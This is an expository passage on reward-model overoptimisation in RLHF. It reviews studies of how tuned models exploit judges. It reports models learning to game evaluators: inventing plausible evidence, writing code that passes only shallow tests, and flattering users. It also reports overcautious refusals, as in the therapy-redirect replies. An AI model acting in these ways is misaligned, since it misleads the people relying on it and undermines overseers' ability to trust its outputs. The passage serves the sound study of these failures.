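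Rating more ordinary answers is therefore a slow way to learn how reliable the judge's top scores are. Ratings of the answers that the judge already scores highest, or of those that a partly tuned model produces, are much more informative. Even these ratings cannot establish in advance how reliable the judge will be at a stronger setting, because an error that is still rare at 3 nats may account for most of the output at 10.

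## Experiments in which a larger model stands in for people

Finding the strength of optimisation at which true benefit peaks requires measuring benefit at many strengths and with several judges. Doing this with human ratings is very expensive, because small differences in quality take many ratings to detect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a large reward model, whose score (the gold reward) they treated as the true benefit. They also had this gold model choose between pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as the proxy judges. Because the gold model can score any number of answers, experimenters can track the gold reward throughout a run.

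### The two curves and their peaks

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the project behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from the model to be tuned, marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a model with 1.2 billion parameters against each judge, using best-of-n or PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no drift penalty.

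As optimisation became stronger, gold reward rose and then fell. Write $G$ for the gain in gold reward over the reference model, in standard deviations of the gold scores. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}=\sqrt D\,\bigl(a-b\sqrt D\bigr),\qquad G_{\text{RL}}=\sqrt D\,\bigl(a-b\log\sqrt D\bigr).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between judges and between the two methods. The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight. The logarithm in the second formula is of $\sqrt D$, so $b$ has to be halved if the formula is written with $\log D$ instead.

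Gao and colleagues did not derive either formula from a theory; they tried several shapes and kept the ones that worked. They chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to $n=1000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to $n=60{,}000$, or 10 nats. This is a harder test than the reinforcement learning formula has passed. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong very close to zero drift, where its slope is infinite. A version with $\log(1+\sqrt D)$ avoids this but predicted the later part of the curve much worse.

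The peaks follow by differentiating with respect to $\sqrt D$. For best-of-n, the slope is $a-2b\sqrt D$, which is zero at

$$\sqrt D=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad G_{\max}=\frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\log\sqrt D-b$, so the peak is at

$$\sqrt D=e^{a/b-1},\qquad G_{\max}=b\,e^{a/b-1}.$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ here are round numbers for illustration, not fitted. With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, best-of-n peaks at $\sqrt D=2$, or $D=4$ nats (about 148 draws), with a gain of 1.00. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.25$, reinforcement learning peaks at $\sqrt D=e^{1.4}=4.06$, or $D=16.4$ nats, with a gain of 1.01.

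| Drift (nats) | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 40 | out of reach | 0.88 |

According to the formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain when the drift reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times. Best-of-n rarely gets that far in practice. In this example it would take about 24 million draws per prompt.

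The best drift for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to $b$. If $b$ is 0.20 instead of 0.25, it rises from 16 to 55 nats. With these numbers, stopping too early is a smaller error than stopping too late. A developer who assumes $b$ is 0.25 when it is 0.20 stops at 16 nats and misses 12% of the available gain, while one who makes the opposite mistake continues to 55 nats and ends up 27% below the peak.

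Gao and colleagues suggest that the two constants reflect different kinds of error. Independent noise slows the gain but never reverses it, so it would make $a$ lower than the slope of the judge's own score. They attribute most of the $b$ term to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. This fits the finding that larger judges had a smaller $b$, but the curves alone cannot establish the cause.

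### What moved the peak, and what did not

Making the judge larger clearly helped. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the judge's number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ fixed for all judges, while $b$ fell as the judges grew. More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Using 8,000 different comparisons helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not.

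A tuned model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from tuning, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same drift. The gap between the judge's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger model therefore did not seem to find the judge's errors sooner, even though it was more capable. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

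Perhaps the most practical result is that the drift penalty, weighted by $\beta$, acted like early stopping. In these experiments, runs with and without the penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against drift, and penalised runs settled at some point along it. At a given drift, a penalised run earned a higher score from the judge, but its gold reward was not measurably higher.

If this holds generally, a developer could use either a penalty or a shorter run, whichever is more convenient. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's clipping also slows drift without a penalty, and they could not explain why it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did.

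Drift was a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to overoptimise. Some changes to a model raise $D$ without affecting any score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while raising $D$ only slightly. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the judge's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A developer who finds that best-of-n works best at 4 nats therefore should not set a 4-nat limit for PPO, because in the example above that would give up about a sixth of the gain.

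The formula also suggests how much a developer might gain by retraining the judge on fresh comparisons during a run. Suppose there are $k$ rounds, each covering an equal share of the total $\sqrt D$. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and the distances $\sqrt D$ add up, the gain is

$$G=\sqrt D\,\bigl(a-b\log\sqrt D+b\log k\bigr).$$

This puts the peak $k$ times as far away in $\sqrt D$ and makes it $k$ times as high. Four rounds would raise the gain in the example from 1.01 to about 4.1 standard deviations, at 263 nats. Such a large improvement is hard to believe, and Gao and colleagues say that the result, which they did not test, can only hold up to some maximum number of rounds.

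Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026) report that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO-type training. The DPO loss also gives a reason to expect trouble from long training. If a pair of answers has a single recorded label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, so a finite $\beta$ does not by itself stop the model from moving further on every pass through the data.

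### How much drift the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues look for one, asking in particular how a limit on drift should change with the number of comparisons $M$.

They start with a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible answers, whose benefits are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. Someone records $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers without knowing which prompt will come later. A tuning method then sees the comparisons and the prompt and chooses a relevant answer, with a drift of at most $D$ from a reference model that knows nothing about benefit. However well the method uses the data, its gain satisfies

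$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $D$ is the familiar $\sqrt D$ ceiling. The part with $M$ follows from counting, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which at most $2pM$ on average are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected benefit is the average. The method's expected gain therefore cannot exceed the expected advantage of the best relevant answer among those compared.

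Call that advantage $Z$, and set it to zero if no such answer is above average. For any $t>0$, $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t\times\text{advantage}}$ over the relevant answers compared. Its mean is therefore at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Jensen's inequality puts $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$ below the logarithm of that mean, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\;\le\;\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

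The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}/\sigma$, which gives the bound.

Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this limit. It chooses about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compares every pair, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and reveals their full ranking. The tuned model then draws about $e^D$ of the relevant answers at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked one. When both $D$ and $p\sqrt{M}$ are large, the gain is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\log(p\sqrt{M})\}}$. Since $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, this gain and the limit differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$. The same approach works with noisy labels if the answers are ranked by the share of comparisons they win, but averaging out the errors takes more data.

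The gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M,D)}$, where $D$ is the limit on drift. While $D$ is below roughly $\log M$, raising it increases the gain. Above that point, the data limit the gain, and allowing more drift does not help. Aouad and colleagues conclude that $D$ should grow in proportion to $\log M$.

This determines how the budget should grow but not how large it should be. For 30,000 comparisons, the upper bound stops rising at 11 nats if every answer is relevant to every prompt ($p=1$), and at 6.4 nats if only one in a hundred is. The construction with $p=1$ levels off near 5.5 nats. Nobody knows what $p$ would be for a real dataset, since it is a simplified stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. The upper bound does imply that ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more nats.

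The theorem also explains why benefit would level off, but not why it would fall. In the construction, the judge scores each answer at its expected benefit given the comparisons, so score and benefit agree on average at every optimisation strength. Drift beyond the limit therefore adds no benefit but does no harm. Benefit falls only if the judge overrates answers it has little information about, as real reward models apparently do. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than $\log M$ risks overoptimisation, which is plausible but does not follow from the theorem.

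The returns to data are low. To leading order, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the largest achievable gain by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log 300{,}000}{\log 30{,}000}}=\sqrt{\frac{12.61}{10.31}}\approx1.11,$$

so ten times the data brings only about 11% more. A gain half as large again would take about 12 billion comparisons. These figures assume that the comparisons are collected once, in advance. The theorem doesn't cover a developer who keeps collecting comparisons of the answers that the tuned model currently gives.

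To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of questions that people had asked chatbots, sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and had the gold model compare the answers in 300 pairs per prompt. The judges' training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured gold reward on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each judge, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any $n$ up to 8,192 (about 8 nats). They did the same with the exponential tilt.

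For the 0.6-billion-parameter judges with best-of-n and noise-free labels, a curve of the form $c_0+c_1\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. Across all ten combinations of judge size, label noise and method, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation. Label noise changed a third of the labels but made the fit only slightly worse.

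The experiment firmly rules out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but it barely distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter judges, $\log M$ scored 0.990 with clean labels and did marginally better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ with noisy ones. The larger judges favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were clean. Because each fit also has a free constant $c_0$, the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. That constant also means the 11% figure comes from the theory and is not a measured increase.

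A more serious problem for anyone setting a drift limit is that Aouad and colleagues fitted the *height* of the peak against $M$ but not its position, so their claim that the best drift grows like $\log M$ remains untested. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Finally, they did not train any model against the judges. Their "tilt" reweights the 8,192 sampled answers, which limits drift to about 9 nats, so the results do not show how a trained model would behave at 20 or 50 nats.

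### Making the judge more cautious

If extra data helps so little, a developer might instead train several judges on the same comparisons and distrust high scores on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models and reproduced the main pattern. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and the tuned model 1.4 billion. They trained five judges on the same data, changing only its order and the random starting values of each judge's final layer. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people.

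They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two methods, which are more cautious, showed no overoptimisation with best-of-n up to $n=12{,}500$. With judges of 44 million parameters, the final gold reward was about 30% higher for an ensemble than for a single judge, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Simple averaging still overoptimised with noisy labels, since one judge that badly overrates an answer can pull up the average.

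Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small drift penalty ($\beta=0.01$). With a single judge, the penalty weight had to be twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

The percentage gains probably overstate the benefit for a developer who stops optimising at the right time. Coste and colleagues compared gold reward at the end of each run, after gold reward in the single-judge runs had peaked. An ensemble that only prevented the later fall would score much better on this measure, even if its peak were no higher.

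An ensemble also does not protect against errors that its members share. The five judges were trained from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons, so they may well all overrate the same kind of answer, leaving no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) state this limitation in their paper's title, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

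Another approach is to train a single judge to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train an ordinary reward model on people's comparisons. They then repeatedly use best-of-64 to find the answers this judge currently scores highest, and lower those scores relative to the scores of the reference model's typical answers. A second term in the loss keeps the judge consistent with the recorded comparisons. The judge should therefore give high scores only where the comparisons support them.

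Xu and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of about 1 billion parameters. A language model with 32 billion parameters stood in for human judges and compared each summary with one written by a person. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tuned model won.

| Judge | Drift penalty | Win rate | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
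| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, training against the ordinary judge led to a collapse, but training against the pessimistic judge did not, even when the model drifted 114 nats. This is good evidence that a large drift need not by itself make summaries worse. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic judge did some harm, presumably because it kept the model away from good answers. The best result with the pessimistic judge was only 0.6 percentage points above that of an ordinary judge with an ordinary penalty, so the benefit of the pessimistic judge on this task was mainly that it removed the need for a penalty. Its advantage was larger in continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the method scored 98.3 against 91.8 for penalised PPO, though the measure of positive sentiment used for scoring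 also supplied the training labels.

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue generally against relying on drift limits, which they say can be useful but "hide the deeper question of what objective should be optimized". A KL limit keeps the model away from some of the judge's errors, but it corrects none of the judge's wrong scores and restricts good changes as well as bad ones. The finding that a penalty works like early stopping supports their argument, because it means the penalty selects a point on the curve without raising it.

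Wang and colleagues also argue that ordinary pessimism ignores too much of the judge's ranking. Suppose three answers have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and the scores for this prompt may be wrong by up to 1 point in total. A model that maximises its worst-case benefit should give the first two answers equally often, because this limits the effect of an error in any one score. But that ignores the judge's higher score for the first answer. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case *regret*, which is how far the model falls short of the best choice under the same set of corrected scores. The model should then give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. If the judge ranks answers correctly but gets the distances between them wrong, minimising worst-case regret never does worse than maximising worst-case benefit.

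For training, they turned the idea into a bonus added to the judge's scores and increased the assumed error as drift grew. They compared this method with others on a model of 0.5 billion parameters, using no drift penalty for any method, and averaged the results over five runs. The judge agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs.

| Method | Highest gain in gold reward | Drift at that point (nats) |
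|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO (a PPO variant that compares answers to the same prompt) | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble, disagreement penalised | 1.00 | 36 |
| Worst-case benefit | 0.79 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32 |

Here the ensembles peaked below plain PPO, which seems to contradict Coste and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because this table compares the best point of each run and Coste and colleagues compared the last. A cautious judge may help most when a developer cannot tell when to stop optimising. The models and data also differ, so the reason for the disagreement is uncertain.

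The regret method beats GRPO, on which it is built, by 0.16. Wang and colleagues chose its settings using a stronger reward model as the referee, which a developer with no access to the truth could not do. They note that all the methods can deteriorate after drifting too far. Changing the objective raised the peak in this experiment but did not remove the need to decide when to stop.

### What a simulated truth cannot show

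Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At $n=10$ the judge's top-scoring answer was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. At $n=100$ it was a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, and at $n=30{,}000$ it was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. By the experiment's standard, the pothole is therefore a better answer than the sponge, though most people would disagree.

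A single riddle proves little about averages over many prompts, but it illustrates an error these experiments can't detect. They measure how far the judge departs from the gold model that labelled its training data, but not how far those labels depart from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. If the gold model overrates long answers, the judges will learn to do the same from its labels, and longer answers will count as progress in the experiment. Gold reward could then keep rising after true benefit had started to fall.

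The opposite error is also possible. The gold model is itself a reward model trained on limited data, and strong optimisation produces strange answers, so gold reward might sometimes fall because the gold model gives low scores to answers that people would like. A larger gold model makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The drift at which gold reward peaks is therefore a doubtful guide to the drift at which people would benefit most, even for the same tuned model and judge.

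All the tuned models were also small, with at most 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues did not think these models could deliberately manipulate a judge. They expect that a model that could might break the trends they found, so their formulas are a poor basis for predictions about much stronger systems.

Adding noise to the labels makes the simulation only slightly more realistic. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and Aouad and colleagues drew them from the Bradley-Terry model. Random errors like these average out as comparisons accumulate. But if most labellers prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct, the judge would only learn that preference more accurately from a larger dataset.

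## Experiments in which people score the result

When people compare a model's answers, the ratings rise and then fall as optimisation gets stronger, as they do in simulations. Using human ratings removes one weakness of the simulations, which use a second reward model in place of people. But human ratings are still an imperfect measure of true benefit, since people sometimes approve of answers that are wrong or bad for them.

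### Summaries at different strengths

Stiennon and colleagues ran the clearest test of this kind in 2020, two years before the simulated curves. They wanted to know how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless, so they used PPO to train models against a judge with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the penalty weight $\beta$. They measured benefit by how often labellers preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one the poster had written.

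With light optimisation, labellers preferred the optimised model's summaries to the reference model's. As optimisation increased, this preference peaked and then fell, even though the judge predicted further improvement. Eventually the judge's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues show the peak in a plot and don't state its drift, but their other figures give a sense of scale. Three models that they trained against this judge ended up at these drifts:

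| β | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving $\beta$ multiplied the drift by five, which is close to the factor of four that the exponential tilt would give in theory if the judge's scores were normally distributed. A fairly small error in $\beta$ can therefore cause a large error in drift.

The final models were trained with $\beta=0.05$ and a later version of the judge. The model with 1.3 billion parameters drifted 18 nats and the one with 6.7 billion drifted 14. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned from examples. The paper also prints summaries from a model that had drifted 250 nats, which are long, badly written and full of odd mannerisms, but still convey the rough gist of the post. On this task, 14 to 18 nats worked well and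 250 was far too much, but these figures don't carry over to page-length answers because the summaries were under 48 tokens long.

Part of the improvement came from length. The tuned models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length statistically reduced the labellers' preference for them by about 5 percentage points. The judge favoured length more than people did. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the judge with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 63% of the time. A bias like this could explain why the overoptimised summaries were so long, though nobody traced the fall to it.

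The position of the peak also depends on the judge. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws, or 6.6 nats, to optimise against several reward models and against ROUGE, an automatic score that counts words and phrases shared with a human-written summary. Labellers' preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models. They also mention, without showing the data, that best-of-n and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when the judge's average score was the same, although PPO had drifted further. Gao and colleagues later found a similar result in simulation, which supports comparing methods by score rather than by drift.

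A drop in how often the judge agrees with people is weak evidence of overoptimisation, because the outputs may also have become harder to compare. On pairs of summaries from the untuned model with 6.7 billion parameters, the larger judge agreed with labellers 70% of the time, but on pairs from the tuned model it agreed only 62% of the time. The labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71% to about 60%, so the tuned model's summaries were probably just closer in quality and harder to tell apart.

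### Conversations, and a second judge

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tuned chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. For much of the training, the judge's score rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt D$. They explain this with a short argument. Suppose training changes the model by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Drift is at its minimum, zero, when $\varepsilon=0$, so it grows with $\varepsilon^2$. Nobody has yet optimised the reference model for the score, so there the score should change in proportion to $\varepsilon$. For some constants $c$ and $g$,

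$$D\approx c\,\varepsilon^2,\qquad \text{gain in score}\approx g\,\varepsilon\approx\frac{g}{\sqrt c}\sqrt D.$$

Bai and colleagues guessed that this relation might be an upper bound on the score at a given drift, and Mroueh's later upper bound has the same shape. The relation helps a developer predict the judge's score, but not the drift at which benefit peaks.

The drift penalty had very little effect in these runs. Its weight was 0.001 and drift was usually below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. In practice, the length of training determined the optimisation strength.

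To test whether the judge's score could be trusted, researchers had crowdworkers chat with versions of the model saved at different stages of training and choose between two replies at every turn. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. One point of judge score corresponds to 174 Elo points. The model improved considerably during training, but by much less than expected from the judge's scores.

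A significant part of the shortfall came from testing the model on different material from that used in training, rather than from overoptimisation. During training, the judge scored single replies to conversations that other models had written, but in the crowdworker tests the models being compared wrote every reply. When Bai and colleagues ran the judge on the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its prediction came much closer to the human result. The rest of the shortfall may be due to the judge's errors.

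Crowdworkers also rated best-of-n answers with $n$ equal to 1, 4, 16 and 64, and each increase produced clearly better answers. $n=64$ is only 3.2 nats by the standard formula, so this experiment probably covers only the rising part of the curve.

Because human tests are slow and expensive, Bai and colleagues also split their comparisons in half and trained a separate judge on each half. They optimised models against the first judge and scored the results with the second. The two judges agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, which suggests that the models had begun to exploit errors peculiar to the first judge. Larger judges were more robust. In a related comparison, models trained against small judges eventually scored poorly with the largest one.

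Further training may still be worthwhile after a gap opens between the two judges' scores, because the second judge's score can keep rising, only more slowly. In *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes *overfitting*, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task, from overoptimisation, where the measured objective is wrong. A second judge is good for detecting that the first has overfitted to its half of the data but, like an ensemble, it misses errors that the judges share. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this and call these experiments inconclusive.

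Bai and colleagues also found that the same strength of optimisation can be too much for one goal and too little for another. Earlier in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Harmlessness was easy to learn because refusing was enough to earn a high score. Harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range covered by the judge's training data, while helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness and underoptimised for helpfulness. Weaker optimisation would have made the second problem worse, so they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts instead.

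### Approval and benefit

Let $a$ be the approval that an answer would receive on average if any number of raters could judge it, $b$ its true benefit, and $r$ the judge's score, all on the same scale. The judge's error has two parts:

$$r-b=(r-a)+(a-b).$$

Experiments scored by people measure $a$, so they can reveal the judge's failure to match the raters (the first part) but not the raters' failure to track benefit (the second).

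If the judge predicted approval perfectly, its score would be approval itself, so an experiment scored by people would never show a decline under the exponential tilt, even if benefit fell.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to difficult questions. Correct answers make up 40% of its output, and raters approve of them 60% of the time. Clumsy wrong answers make up 50% and get 20% approval. Polished wrong answers make up only 10% but get 80% approval, because their mistakes are hard to see. A judge that predicts these approval rates exactly leads to the following results:

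| Setting | Approval | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 42% | 40% |
| β = 0.4 | 55% | 53% |
| β = 0.2 | 64% | 54% |
| β = 0.1 | 73% | 35% |

A developer who relied on raters would choose the last row, where the model is correct less often than before tuning. These numbers are invented, but experiments with real models have found a similar gap between approval and correctness.

### Wrong answers that convince people

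*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks that allowed correctness to be checked separately from approval. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and a full set of tests determined whether the program was correct.

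The question-answering model was tuned with PPO against two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on human evaluations of arguments for this task. For programming, the judge rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked code in a pilot study. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had 3 minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had 10 minutes per program and could run it. They were not told which model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

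| Task and judge | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general judge | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judge | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so most of the extra approval was not due to greater correctness. With the task-specific judge, evaluators did worse than chance.

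People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after tuning, and they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness does not explain the higher error rate. The rate rose for most individual evaluators, including 90% of the programmers.

The tuned question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The untuned model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed its error. In programming, the tuned model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few tests evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untuned model's program.

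The programming judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators', close to the 0.63 between the evaluators themselves. Actual correctness correlated less with the evaluators' verdicts, at 0.49, so a judge that imitated people even better would not have solved the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This also makes it unlikely that a faulty training set-up caused the original result.

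The experiment compares models only before and after tuning, not at strengths in between, so it cannot show where correctness peaked. It shows that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, but not that correctness fell substantially. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so it is unclear whether the effect would be larger or smaller today. More time or better tools would presumably help the evaluators, though Wen and colleagues didn't test this. The task-specific judge was trained on data from evaluators who had no time limit, and the problem still occurred.

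### Flattery that people rate highly

Advice about personal conflicts can't be checked against a correct answer, so it is harder to separate whether people like the advice from whether it helps them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond when an AI tells them that they acted rightly. It tested 11 chat models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a dispute, using posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

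In the first of two experiments, 804 people read about a dispute of this kind and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. Half read a reply that affirmed the person's actions, and the others read one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the second, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set the AI either to affirm the user or not to. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

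Flattery made people surer that they were in the right, by 2.04 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

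If a developer trained a judge on ratings like these, the judge would learn to reward flattery. Lambert recounts a real case of this incentive, in which users in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, preferred a sycophantic update of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update soon afterwards, in 2025.

The size of the harm is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later apologised, and the effect was much smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which makes harm to judgement plausible even in those cases. The experiments compare two kinds of reply and do not vary optimisation strength, so they show which way human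 ratings would push a model but not how quickly.

### What more ratings can repair

More ratings can reduce the first part of the error, the judge's failure to match its raters. One way is to average out disagreement. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority verdict of three labellers instead of a single verdict, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Another way is to collect ratings where the judge is least reliable. Bai and colleagues tested this by training two judges on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first judge's comparisons all came from the original collection. Two thirds of the second judge's were newer comparisons of stronger answers, which came from best-of-n or from models the researchers had already tuned. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained against the second judge. Since both judges had the same amount of data, the improvement came from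 rating better answers.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not fix the second part, because a thousand more evaluators with the same ten minutes would still approve about 48% of wrong programs. A judge that predicts approval more accurately can even make the problem harder to notice, because the decline that labellers saw in the summaries appeared only where they disagreed with the judge. Forecasts of human approval have the same limitation.

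The second part shrinks only if the raters' scores become better evidence of benefit. In the earlier summarisation project by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labellers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and comparing their ratings with the researchers' own. They also asked labellers to write down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post would have missed. These steps work when the researchers can recognise a good answer themselves. For a difficult program, a developer needs tests that a superficial solution would fail, and for personal advice, the developer needs some evidence of how things turned out for the person who asked.

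## Experiments with language-model judges and rubrics as the reward

Rubrics can narrow the gap between what people approve of and what benefits them. Experts can list in advance what a good answer must contain, and a language model can check every answer against the list. This gives developers a cheap judge for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can test whether an answer is right. When a model is trained against such a judge, the quality of its answers rises and then falls, as it does with a reward model, but the judge's mistakes follow a different pattern.

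### From a checklist to a score

In the simplest version, the developer prompts a language model to grade each answer, for example from 0 to 9. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made these grades finer by averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a judge split equally between 7 and 8 gives 7.5.

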